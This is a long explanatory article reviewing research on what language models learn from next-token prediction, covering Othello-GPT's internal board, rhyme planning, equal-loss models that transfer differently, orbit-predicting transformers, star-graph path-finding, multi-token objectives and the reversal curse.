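That board game was Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises that the model never received the rules or saw the board. It still reliably produced legal moves, even though the legality of a move depends on discs across the whole board. Beckmann and Queloz ask whether it relied on superficial statistics about move sequences or kept track of the position.

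Li and colleagues found with probes that the activations contained the state of the board. Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear probe, which only computes sums of the activations multiplied by fixed weights, could recover it. They also found a linear representation of which discs each move was flipping. Ma and Rui (2026) note in *Where's the Plan?* that this work established that researchers could alter the model's behaviour by manipulating the internal board, which would not be possible if the board were merely an incidental trace. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its internal board and then using it to predict legal moves.

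The result holds for more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy on what they call unsupervised grounding, and consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier experiments that the models represent the board internally.

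But in papers from 2024 and 2025, Vafa and colleagues reported that the internal board is fragile, especially where different boards have the same set of legal next moves. Two such boards may allow different moves a few turns later, but distinguishing them does not immediately help a model that has to predict only the next move.

Rofin and colleagues explain both findings with their three routes. They trained a six-layer transformer on random games and counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves. After fitting probes to the finished model, they repeated the training run with the same starting weights and data order. At each step they calculated how far each route moved a square's representation towards its final form, and added up the results. The table gives their 95% confidence intervals, where positive numbers mean the route helped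 build the representation.

| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning clearly helped to build the representation of useful squares and had no clear effect on useless ones. The model still learned the useless squares, mostly through circuit sharing, because the weights that track a square when it matters also track it at other times. Pre-caching contributed to a lesser degree, because a disc that is irrelevant now may decide which moves are legal five turns later. Probes recovered the useless squares better than chance, but they recovered the useful ones more accurately in every layer, and the gap widened in the deeper layers.

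The explanation fits the evidence well, but the evidence comes from a single training run. Rofin and colleagues measured only the 16 central squares, at every fourth turn, and the results were noisy across stages of the game. The intervals don't measure how much the results would change with different starting weights. If the explanation is right, Othello-GPT has a real internal board, but the board is most accurate where the next-token objective directly rewards accuracy.

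### What a probe can miss

A successful probe is weak evidence of planning, because the model may not use the information that the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though producing the sequence requires no planning. A sufficiently flexible probe may also learn the task by itself. Wu and colleagues guarded against this in their experiment with sines by using a linear probe. A linear probe cannot calculate sin(10x) from x, so the model must have done the calculation.

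*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, using both probes and interventions on the activations. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line ends, a model must work out how many characters the line already has, how many remain and whether the next word will fit. Claude receives tokens rather than characters laid out on a page, but by the third line of a text it predicted the breaks well for every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters.

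A linear probe on the activations after the first layer predicted the current character count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). The average activations for the different counts form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain the count, but not that the model stores it along a straight line.

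When Gurnee and colleagues erased the part of the activations that holds the count, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They then took a line of 42 characters and replaced its count with the average activations for other counts. Changing those six dimensions of the activations alone changed whether Claude broke the line. This is strong evidence that the model uses the count.

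The model tracks the character count at every token, although the count seldom helps predict the next token. Circuit sharing would produce this pattern, because the same weights that count characters near the end of a line also run at its beginning. Pre-caching might also contribute, and researchers can't separate the two by studying the finished model.

### Planning for a word that comes later

To decide whether to break a line, the model has to look ahead and estimate the length of a word it hasn't produced. But this look-ahead helps it predict the immediate next token, so direct learning can teach it. The same is true of a grammatical task that Hanna and Ameisen gave to Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct next word is "an" only because "accountant" will follow.

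The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a". The model with 14 billion got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and its activations contained features for the coming noun. Switching those features off made correct answers less likely. Multiplying the features by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Both changes had almost no effect where the right answer was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

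Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" only when an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word later and shapes the words that lead up to it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already have a representation of Austin that causes it to write "Austin" two tokens later. That meets the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

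A rhyming couplet is a more demanding test, since the rhyme comes at the end of a whole line. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues recount in *What's the plan?* (2026) that features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the intervention changed the middle of the line as well as its last word.

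They could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the second line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. The injection worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, which could mean either that the model doesn't always plan or that their method missed some plans. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't check.

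They therefore tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, using a simpler method. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for example, they averaged the activations at the end of lines of each kind and added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single token. They could steer all the models, though some of the models that were worst at rhyming responded less well. Given the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B normally ended the couplet with "sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

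Maar and colleagues tested whether the words in the middle of a line prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, even though the text no longer contained the word it was supposed to rhyme with. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models.

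That conclusion may be too strong, because most of the models responded mainly to steering at the last word of the first line. That word sets the rhyme, so steering there could work even if the model had no plan and simply used the word when it had to produce a rhyme. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to steering at the line break.

Ma and Rui compared the two positions more closely in several sizes of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family. They then ran each model on couplets with different rhymes and copied the activations at the line break from one run into another. In Gemma 3 27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect, whereas copying the activations at the last word worked well. So all three models had information about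 the rhyme at the line break, but apparently only Gemma relied on it there.

Failed interventions can also mislead. Ma and Rui found that Gemma transfers the rhyme to the line break through a handful of attention heads, the units that carry information between positions. Replacing the output of one, two or three of these heads did almost nothing, but replacing five together switched the rhyme in 46% of samples. If they had tested only single heads, they might have concluded that none of them was involved. A successful intervention shows that the model can use the altered information on the prompts tested, but not why training put the information there.

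Hanna and Ameisen were more doubtful than Maar and colleagues that models plan couplets. The Qwen-3 models they tested often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom used it to shape the earlier part of the line. The two groups disagree partly because Maar and colleagues count a general preference for a family of rhymes as a plan, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for a particular future word or concept that governs the words before it.

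### Whether look-ahead comes from pre-caching

Rofin and colleagues took a different approach with Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google whose activations had already been broken down into thousands of features using another tool. They switched off 14,565 of these features, one at a time, at a token where the feature was highly active, and compared the change in the next prediction with the total change in later predictions. A high ratio of delayed to immediate effect suggests that pre-caching contributed more to the feature. The features with the highest ratios were mostly for the structure of computer code, such as class definitions and function calls.

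Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions the map relied on. If pre-caching produced look-ahead, features with large delayed effects should have aligned most closely. Instead, features with larger delayed effects tended to align less closely at every distance. They call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation, and conclude that look-ahead arises because predicting nearby tokens requires similar features, not because the model plans.

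The result does count against treating every sign of look-ahead as evidence of a plan. It also helps explain the features for code. A record that a function definition is still open may affect hundreds of later predictions without indicating which token will come five places ahead. Ma and Rui found little long-range look-ahead in ordinary text either. Their probes for a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

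But the result doesn't rule out planning for rhymes. A correlation across thousands of features can hide a few that carry plans, and general text rarely determines a distant word the way a couplet does. Gemma 2 2B is also less than a tenth the size of the Gemma model that used the line break. More fundamentally, planning and pre-caching are different. The choice between "a" and "an" meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, yet direct learning could have produced it, so a model that does little pre-caching could still plan. A more decisive experiment would be to retrain a rhyme-planning model without pre-caching and check whether the plans disappear, but Rofin and colleagues note that retraining large models is usually too expensive.

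## Why the same prediction objective can produce different models

Two networks that give the same probabilities for every text have the same cross-entropy loss, even if they calculate those probabilities differently. The network that training produces therefore also depends on the architecture, the form of the input, the training data and the procedure that adjusts the weights.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A network has to fill in one hidden bracket in a string that contains equal numbers of left and right brackets. One network can do this by counting, which takes two neurons. If the visible brackets include one more right bracket than left, the hidden one must be a left bracket. Another network can use a great many neurons with random weights and combine their outputs so that the answer is always right. Both have the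 lowest possible loss, but they differ when reused for another task, such as measuring how unbalanced an arbitrary string of brackets is. The counting network already computes that quantity, while the other has only random features that combine to give the right answer on the training strings.

Training tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. The architecture contributes to it by making some computations easier to express than others, and the optimiser contributes by moving through the possible weights in a particular way. The input format also matters because it determines which inputs resemble each other before training starts. Data has a different role, because adding examples can make one solution fit better than another. For example, a memorised table of sums and a procedure for adding can fit the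 same data equally well until the data includes a sum missing from the table, which only the procedure gets right.

### The evolution analogy

In a February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used evolution to distinguish an objective from the mechanism it produces. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, but someone working out a sum just does the arithmetic, without reasoning that the right answer will lead to good grades, a good job and eventually children. A monk can use a brain that evolved to promote reproduction to decide on a life of celibacy. Alexander thinks a language model likewise need not answer a maths question by working out which tokens tend to appear near each other.

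This example is a clear counterexample to the redescription fallacy, because selection for reproduction produced a mechanism that makes no reference to reproduction. It is much weaker evidence about what language models contain, because the same selection also produced bacteria and clams, which don't do arithmetic.

Alexander himself calls the comparison between evolution and next-token prediction "slightly off" because it mixes two levels. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, including arithmetic, so evolution produced a brain that learns from experience. Evolution therefore corresponds to the AI company that designs the system, and the brain's own learning corresponds to next-token prediction. Alexander believes the most powerful part of this learning is predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections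 to reduce the errors. On this account, a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

The correction matters because training acts on a language model far more directly than evolution acts on a person's thoughts. Gradient descent adjusts every weight according to its effect on the loss, while natural selection influences how someone does arithmetic only through their genes and years of learning. The comparison with predictive coding avoids this problem, but it depends on disputed neuroscience.

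Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten disputed the comparison between brains and language models. One wrote that prediction is a tool the brain sometimes uses, not its organising principle, and that the brain also learns in other ways. The same commenter added that people make predictions to choose an action, whereas a language model's prediction is the action. Others objected that brains keep learning throughout life while a model's weights stay fixed after training, and that people acquire new goals. One argued that a machine for reducing surprise should be content in a dark room with bland food, which most people would find hellish. Defenders cited the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who treats action as another way of reducing prediction error, but a critic replied that this only changes the meaning of "prediction".

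These objections count against Alexander's stronger claim that people are predictors on every level where an AI is one, but they don't show that a model's mechanism can be inferred from its objective. As another commenter pointed out, next-token prediction "is not a mechanism, it is an objective", and reinforcement learning alone could in principle produce exactly the same weights, although nobody could do this in practice.

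### Equal loss, unequal transfer

In 2022, Hong Liu and colleagues tried to measure how much the choice among equally good predictors matters in a language model. They needed models close to the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows for real text, so they generated artificial text from sources for which they could calculate it. One source was a random grammar, another was a simple statistical process with hidden states, and the most realistic was a language model called OPT, restricted to 2,000 common tokens. For the grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196.

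Their models learned to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one, but with the same kind of loss. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to recover grammatical categories used to generate each sentence but absent from it. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on two such tasks for three models with almost the same loss.

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
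|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that also aimed to spoil later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models have the same architecture and 235 million weights each. The lookup table is an imaginary network whose internal representation consists only of the correct probabilities. It predicts perfectly but was the worst starting point for both tasks. So ordinary training had built something useful beyond the probabilities, even though the loss depends only on them.

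No developer would want the deliberately spoiled model, so it shows only that bad solutions exist. Two other comparisons are closer to normal practice. Training past the point where the loss levelled off still improved accuracy on the later tasks. Larger models were also more accurate than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on text from the grammar, 4.5 on text from the hidden-state process and 2.0 on text from OPT.

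Liu and colleagues explain this by flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. At each step, gradient descent estimates the slope from a small random batch of text. Because text is never fully predictable, these estimates go on varying even when the average loss is as low as it can be, and the weights keep drifting among equally good solutions. The researchers measure flatness by Tr(H), the sum over all the weights of how sharply the loss curves upward, so a lower value means a flatter solution. They prove that, for very small steps and under some assumptions about how the best solutions connect, the weights θ drift according to

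dθ/dt = −¼ ∇Tr(H(θ))

with the gradient taken only along directions that keep the loss at its minimum. The drift therefore goes towards flatter solutions. In the bracket task, they also prove that the flattest solution is one that transfers.

The measurements fit this account. On a third grammar task, the spoiled model had a Tr(H) of 19.3 and the ordinary model had 8.0, and the ordinary model was 5.5 points more accurate. But outside the bracket task, the link between flatness and transfer is only a correlation. The theorem also covers plain gradient descent with random batches, while the experiments used a variant called AdamW.

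In 2022, Liu and colleagues cited a similar earlier result from Tay and others, in which a deep, narrow transformer did better on later tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same pretraining loss. Experiments on planetary orbits have since tested a more specific case, in which a model predicts almost perfectly and the researchers know the law that produced its data.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

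Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that don't involve orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

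The training data consisted of 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, 20 billion tokens in all, with up to ten planets in each solar system. Each coordinate could range from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, a range split into 7,000 bins with one token per bin. The transformer had 109 million weights, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

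To find out what the model had learned, they used a method they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't train a classifier on fixed activations. It relies on the fact that a learner with only a few examples has to guess the rest, so its guesses reveal which patterns it favours. (A result known as the no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner must favour some patterns, because none can do better than the others on average over all possible ones.)

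The researchers made 100 small datasets, each pairing 100 points on orbits with numbers calculated from a different simple formula. Every formula depended only on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' answers on new orbits. If the model extrapolated from the Newtonian state, the copies should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, they gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

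Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the force, using the true values at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. After fine-tuning it on thousands of simulated systems, they ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's output. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The program recovered Newton's law every time from the output of a comparison model that received the true state. Such a program always returns some formula, so the five formulas probably aren't laws that the model had learned, but they do suggest that no single simple law fitted its output. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned rules of thumb that worked for particular tasks.

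They also looked for effects of architecture in a much simpler world, where an object steps left, steps right or stays put on a line of five positions. Five kinds of network learned to predict the object's next move. The researchers then gave each network two scores, where 1 is the best possible. The first measured how consistently the network treated different histories that ended at the same position, and the second measured how well it told apart histories that ended at different positions. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

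Every network's top prediction on this line was a legal move 100% of the time, but a network could achieve that without keeping track of the position, because staying put is always legal. The experiment makes an effect of architecture plausible but doesn't isolate it, because the transformer had twelve layers and the LSTM had two.

### Bins, noise and context length

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit transformer had missed Newton's law, starting with the bins used to represent coordinates. Each of the 7,000 tokens for a coordinate represents one bin and starts training with its own random list of numbers, so neighboring bins start out as unrelated as any other pair. The model has to learn their order from the orbits. Cross-entropy gives little direct help, because a near miss gets no more credit than a distant one.

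In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear estimate of the coordinates from these lists had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker" because Newton's law requires the distance to the sun, which the model can't calculate reliably from a poor map.

They examined the problem further with a simpler task, predicting points on a sine wave. For V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map was roughly

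1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, a model with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map. The formula was fitted to models with at most 1,024 bins. With 7,000 bins, adding more data helped less and less, while reducing the number to 128 greatly improved the map.

A more natural solution is to give the model the coordinates as numbers, without bins. The model then also outputs numbers, so Liu and colleagues had to replace cross-entropy with the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. This changed the task from classification (choosing among bins) to regression (estimating a quantity). Vafa and colleagues had tried regression and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because small errors build up when a regression model generates an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls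 into the sun or flies off to infinity. To address this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, regression beat the best classification models at every amount of data they tried.

These models still didn't represent the force precisely. When a model had access to the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the properties of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes, with an R² of about 0.998. The model had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the positions so far and continue along it.

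The researchers then shortened the context to two positions, and the pattern reversed. The R² was now about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Newtonian mechanics suggests why. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms give the planet's next position if it kept moving in a straight line at a constant speed. The last term adds the effect of the sun's pull, since acceleration is force divided by mass. A model given only two positions can't fit a curve to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to learn the correction to straight-line motion, which is nearly the force itself. This makes the result easy to understand, but also a little less impressive than a rediscovery of Newtonian mechanics.

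The paper's cleanest comparison varies context length while keeping the input format and the loss the same. The switch to continuous coordinates changed both, and the added noise changed the training data too, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. The short-context results also come from regression models, so they don't show whether a model with bins and cross-entropy would represent the force if its context contained only two positions.

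Even in the comparison of context lengths, the models differed in accuracy. Those with longer contexts made smaller errors because fitting a curve to many positions averages out the noise, so Kepler's method was better by the standard of the loss. Liu and colleagues obtained a precise representation of force only by making Kepler's method impractical. They speculate that a model that represents forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data, which would be a reason to accept its larger errors on familiar orbits.

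### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question whether the original transformer had failed. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, they argue that fine-tuning a model to test it can erase the knowledge being tested. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but trained a linear probe on its activations and left its weights unchanged. On 50 tests with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When they fine-tuned the whole model to predict the force, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so a good part of the first probe's accuracy must have come from the model's own processing.

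Fine-tuning weakened the model's representation of speed and distance but not of mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the masses varied widely in pretraining. With so little variety, the model could fit the new examples without using the quantities that Newton's law requires.

The researchers found that fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. None of their models predicted simulated supernova explosions well, and linear probes could barely recover the internal energy of the gas, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. With full fine-tuning, the correlation still reached 0.71, presumably because the model learned the task during the fine-tuning used to test it.

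This is a serious objection to the force test on our solar system, which has only one star, but it is less convincing against the rest of the evidence. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned on thousands of simulated systems whose stars had different masses, and still found no consistent law. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, well below the 0.999 in the short-context model. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe includes Newton's 1/r² but also an additional term, and they describe it as an approximation.

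The two methods also measure different things. A linear probe shows whether the activations contain information about the force. The test by Vafa and colleagues shows whether a model uses the Newtonian state when it learns something new from a few examples. The orbit transformer may well have had approximate information about the force without using it in later learning. The poor map of coordinates is compatible with this. Liu and colleagues measured it in the token embeddings, at the input, while Internò and colleagues found the force easiest to read deep in the network.

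### From simulated worlds to large language models

It is uncertain how much the choice among equally good predictors matters for a large language model. Hong Liu and colleagues saw their clearest differences near the lowest possible loss, and they wrote in 2022 that reaching that point with real text at scale was too expensive. Models further from that point usually differ in loss as well, and they accept that a lower loss generally goes with better performance on later tasks.

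Web text is also far more varied than a list of coordinates. It includes physics textbooks, worked problems and simulation code, all of which connect force with distance in ways that positions alone do not. A rule of thumb that works only for orbits would predict much of this text poorly, so training on it should favour more general solutions, though none of these experiments tested that.

Some of the findings may apply more directly to language models, which also receive numbers as tokens. Ziming Liu and colleagues think that the problem of neighbouring numbers being treated as unrelated could affect any training that uses tokens. Their remedy of a short context would not work for language, because a sentence can depend on a name from twenty pages earlier, whereas a planet's next position depends only on its current position and velocity.

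The evidence on size is mixed. In the 2022 experiments, larger models transferred better than smaller ones with the same loss, which suggests that experiments on small models may underestimate what large ones learn. In the sine-wave experiments, though, making embeddings longer than about eight numbers per token didn't improve the map further, and more data gave diminishing returns. A failure in a small simulated world is therefore poor evidence that next-token prediction can't teach a model the law behind its data. To attribute either a failure or a success to the objective, a researcher has to show that the result persists with other input formats, architectures and data.

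## What changes when the prediction objective is changed

The effect of a training objective is easiest to see when researchers change only the objective and keep the data and architecture fixed. This is hard to do because a new objective often needs a different input or a different kind of attention. Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* introduced a path-finding puzzle that other researchers have since used to compare many objectives.

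### Teacher forcing and the star graph

When a model generates an answer, any mistakes it makes become part of the text it continues. During training, a method called teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, even where it would have chosen others.

A common criticism of language models is that small errors accumulate during generation. If a model has a 1% chance of an error at each token, it has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan think this criticism misses a deeper problem, because it assumes that training has produced a model that is right 99% of the time at each step. A program that checks the answer and backtracks might still correct such a model's errors. They asked whether teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor in the first place.

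In their puzzle, several separate paths lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, a start and a goal, and has to write out the path between them. A small example with two arms would be:

8→60, 7→12, 31→8, 45→3, 7→31, 12→45. Start: 7. Goal: 60.

The answer is 7, 31, 8, 60. The simple way to find it is to work backwards, since the only connection into 60 is from 8, the only one into 8 is from 31 and the only one into 31 is from 7. But under teacher forcing, the model already has "7, 31" in its input when it predicts the next number, so it can find the connection that begins with 31 and copy the 8. This shortcut works for every step except the choice between 12 and 31. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

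Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to search backwards only from the first choice. This training signal is weak, because a search with one wrong step usually ends in the wrong place and scores no better than a random guess. With ten possible operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and the loss would not show which ones were nearly right.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and the recurrent model Mamba on 200,000 graphs of a given shape. The models reproduced the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with d arms, they found the right path only about 1/d of the time (20% for five arms), no better than guessing. When given a wrong first step, they almost always followed that arm to its end, as they would if they had learned the shortcut.

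The objective rewards the right solution here, since guessing among five arms gives a loss of 1.61 nats per answer and searching backwards would give none. The problem is therefore that training does not find this solution, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes this failure to optimisation under the next-token objective.

Changing the data can also fix the problem. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path from the goal back to the start, even models without pretraining learned the task. The loss and architecture were unchanged, so the original failure came from combining teacher forcing with text in an awkward order. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also changes the data, inserting a later part of the path into the training text as a subgoal while keeping ordinary teacher forcing.

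The diagnosis is still disputed. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reported that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in some other settings. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) agrees that the shortcut absorbs nearly all of the training signal, but presents several ways for ordinary language models to solve the task. It also attributes the difficulty to the task's simplicity, which leaves no smaller parts for a model to learn first.

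It is therefore unclear how often the same thing happens with ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve a conflict using the backstory it has just read, without learning to plan a backstory that makes the resolution possible. They concede that this would be hard to test. The rhyming experiments are evidence against a general inability to plan, since Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B can select a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it.

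### Predicting more than the next token

Bachmann and Nagarajan also changed the objective. In "teacherless" training, they replaced the correct answer in the input with meaningless tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This removes the shortcut, but in most cases it made the task too hard for the models to fit the training data. On some of the easier graphs, they did fit it and solved new examples too. They learned the later points on the path first, which suggests they had discovered the backward search.

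Most other versions of multi-token prediction keep the ordinary next-token loss and add a loss for tokens further ahead. According to *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025), researchers first used such methods mainly to speed up generation, and a version with several output units improved the quality of the generated text mostly in coding.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, report that multi-token prediction consistently beat next-token prediction at path-finding, Countdown (a number game) and logic problems. They also prove that multi-token prediction leads a simplified two-layer transformer on the star graph to attend to the goal first and then trace the path backwards. In their account, multi-token prediction provides a cleaner training signal than next-token prediction.

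But predicting more tokens doesn't always help enough. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares several objectives on the same eight-layer design. On graphs with five arms of length five, models that predicted up to four extra tokens failed, and only a model trained to predict the order in which tokens would appear was always right. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), models that learned to predict their own next internal state solved close to 100% of the graphs of every shape tested. In the same paper's tests on stories, several methods with extra token predictions made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token.

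These experiments come fairly close to isolating the objective, since the graphs and most of the network stay the same. They show that a richer objective can make a solution easier to find. However, a star graph has one correct answer and an obvious order for working it out, so Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, tested open-ended tasks inspired by creative work. They modelled these tasks partly on wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers.", where the writer has to think of the punchline before the question.

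Their simplest task has the same structure. Suppose each training example names two cities in the same country and then the country, and the model must produce new examples. The natural method is to choose a country and then pick two of its cities. Under teacher forcing, the model sees both cities before it names the country, which makes the country easy to predict. It then has to learn separately which cities can follow which. With 100 countries of 50 cities each, the natural method requires learning 5,000 links between cities and countries, while there are 245,000 ordered pairs of cities in the same country.

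Nagarajan and colleagues used abstract symbols rather than cities, and measured the share of a model's outputs that followed the rule, were absent from the training data and didn't repeat one another. Fine-tuning a Gemma model with 2 billion weights using a mixture of teacherless and next-token training raised this share nearly fivefold on the two tasks that involved finding connections. The next-token version mostly failed by repeating its training examples. Both versions started from the same model and used the same data, so the result is good evidence about the effect of the objective.

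This result is also milder than the one on the star graph. The next-token models did learn something, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data. A much smaller GPT-2 gained little or nothing from teacherless training. On real news summaries, larger GPT-2 models trained with it produced only slightly more varied text at the same quality, and on one of the two datasets the difference wasn't always noticeable.

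### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, described another failure, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, give the well-known example of GPT-4, which could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but struggled to name her son. Models can often make the same inference when the fact is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieving the fact from the weights.

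The next-token objective gives a simple reason to expect this. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains the model to predict her name after his, but not his name after hers. A model could therefore reach the lowest possible loss on that sentence without being able to make the reverse prediction. This differs from the star graph, where the loss does reward the ability that the model lacks.

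Changing the training data should therefore help models answer reversed questions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-token prediction but trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the word order within chosen parts such as names. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained only forwards with the same amount of computation.

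The objective can also be changed so that the model predicts tokens in any position. A masked language model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. A masked diffusion model extends this to generation by starting with an entirely hidden answer and gradually filling it in. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, they chose a random fraction t between 0 and 1, hid each token with probability t, and used the loss

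L = −E[ (1/t) · Σ log q(xᵢ | visible tokens) ]

where the sum covers only the hidden tokens. Dividing by t makes up for the smaller number of predictions when few tokens are hidden.

LLaDA was competitive with Llama 3 8B on standard tests, and its overall performance improved with computation about as fast as that of next-token models trained on the same data. Most of the abilities tested therefore don't seem to depend on predicting text from left to right. Given a line from a Chinese poem, LLaDA supplied the following line 48.8% of the time and the preceding line 42.4% of the time, compared with 82.7% and 34.3% for GPT-4o. LLaDA's gap between the two directions was smaller partly because it did much worse than GPT-4o on the following line, though it did better on the preceding one. The objective may not be the only cause of these differences, because the models also differ in data and size,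 and LLaDA has no causal mask, the restriction that stops most language models from attending to later tokens.

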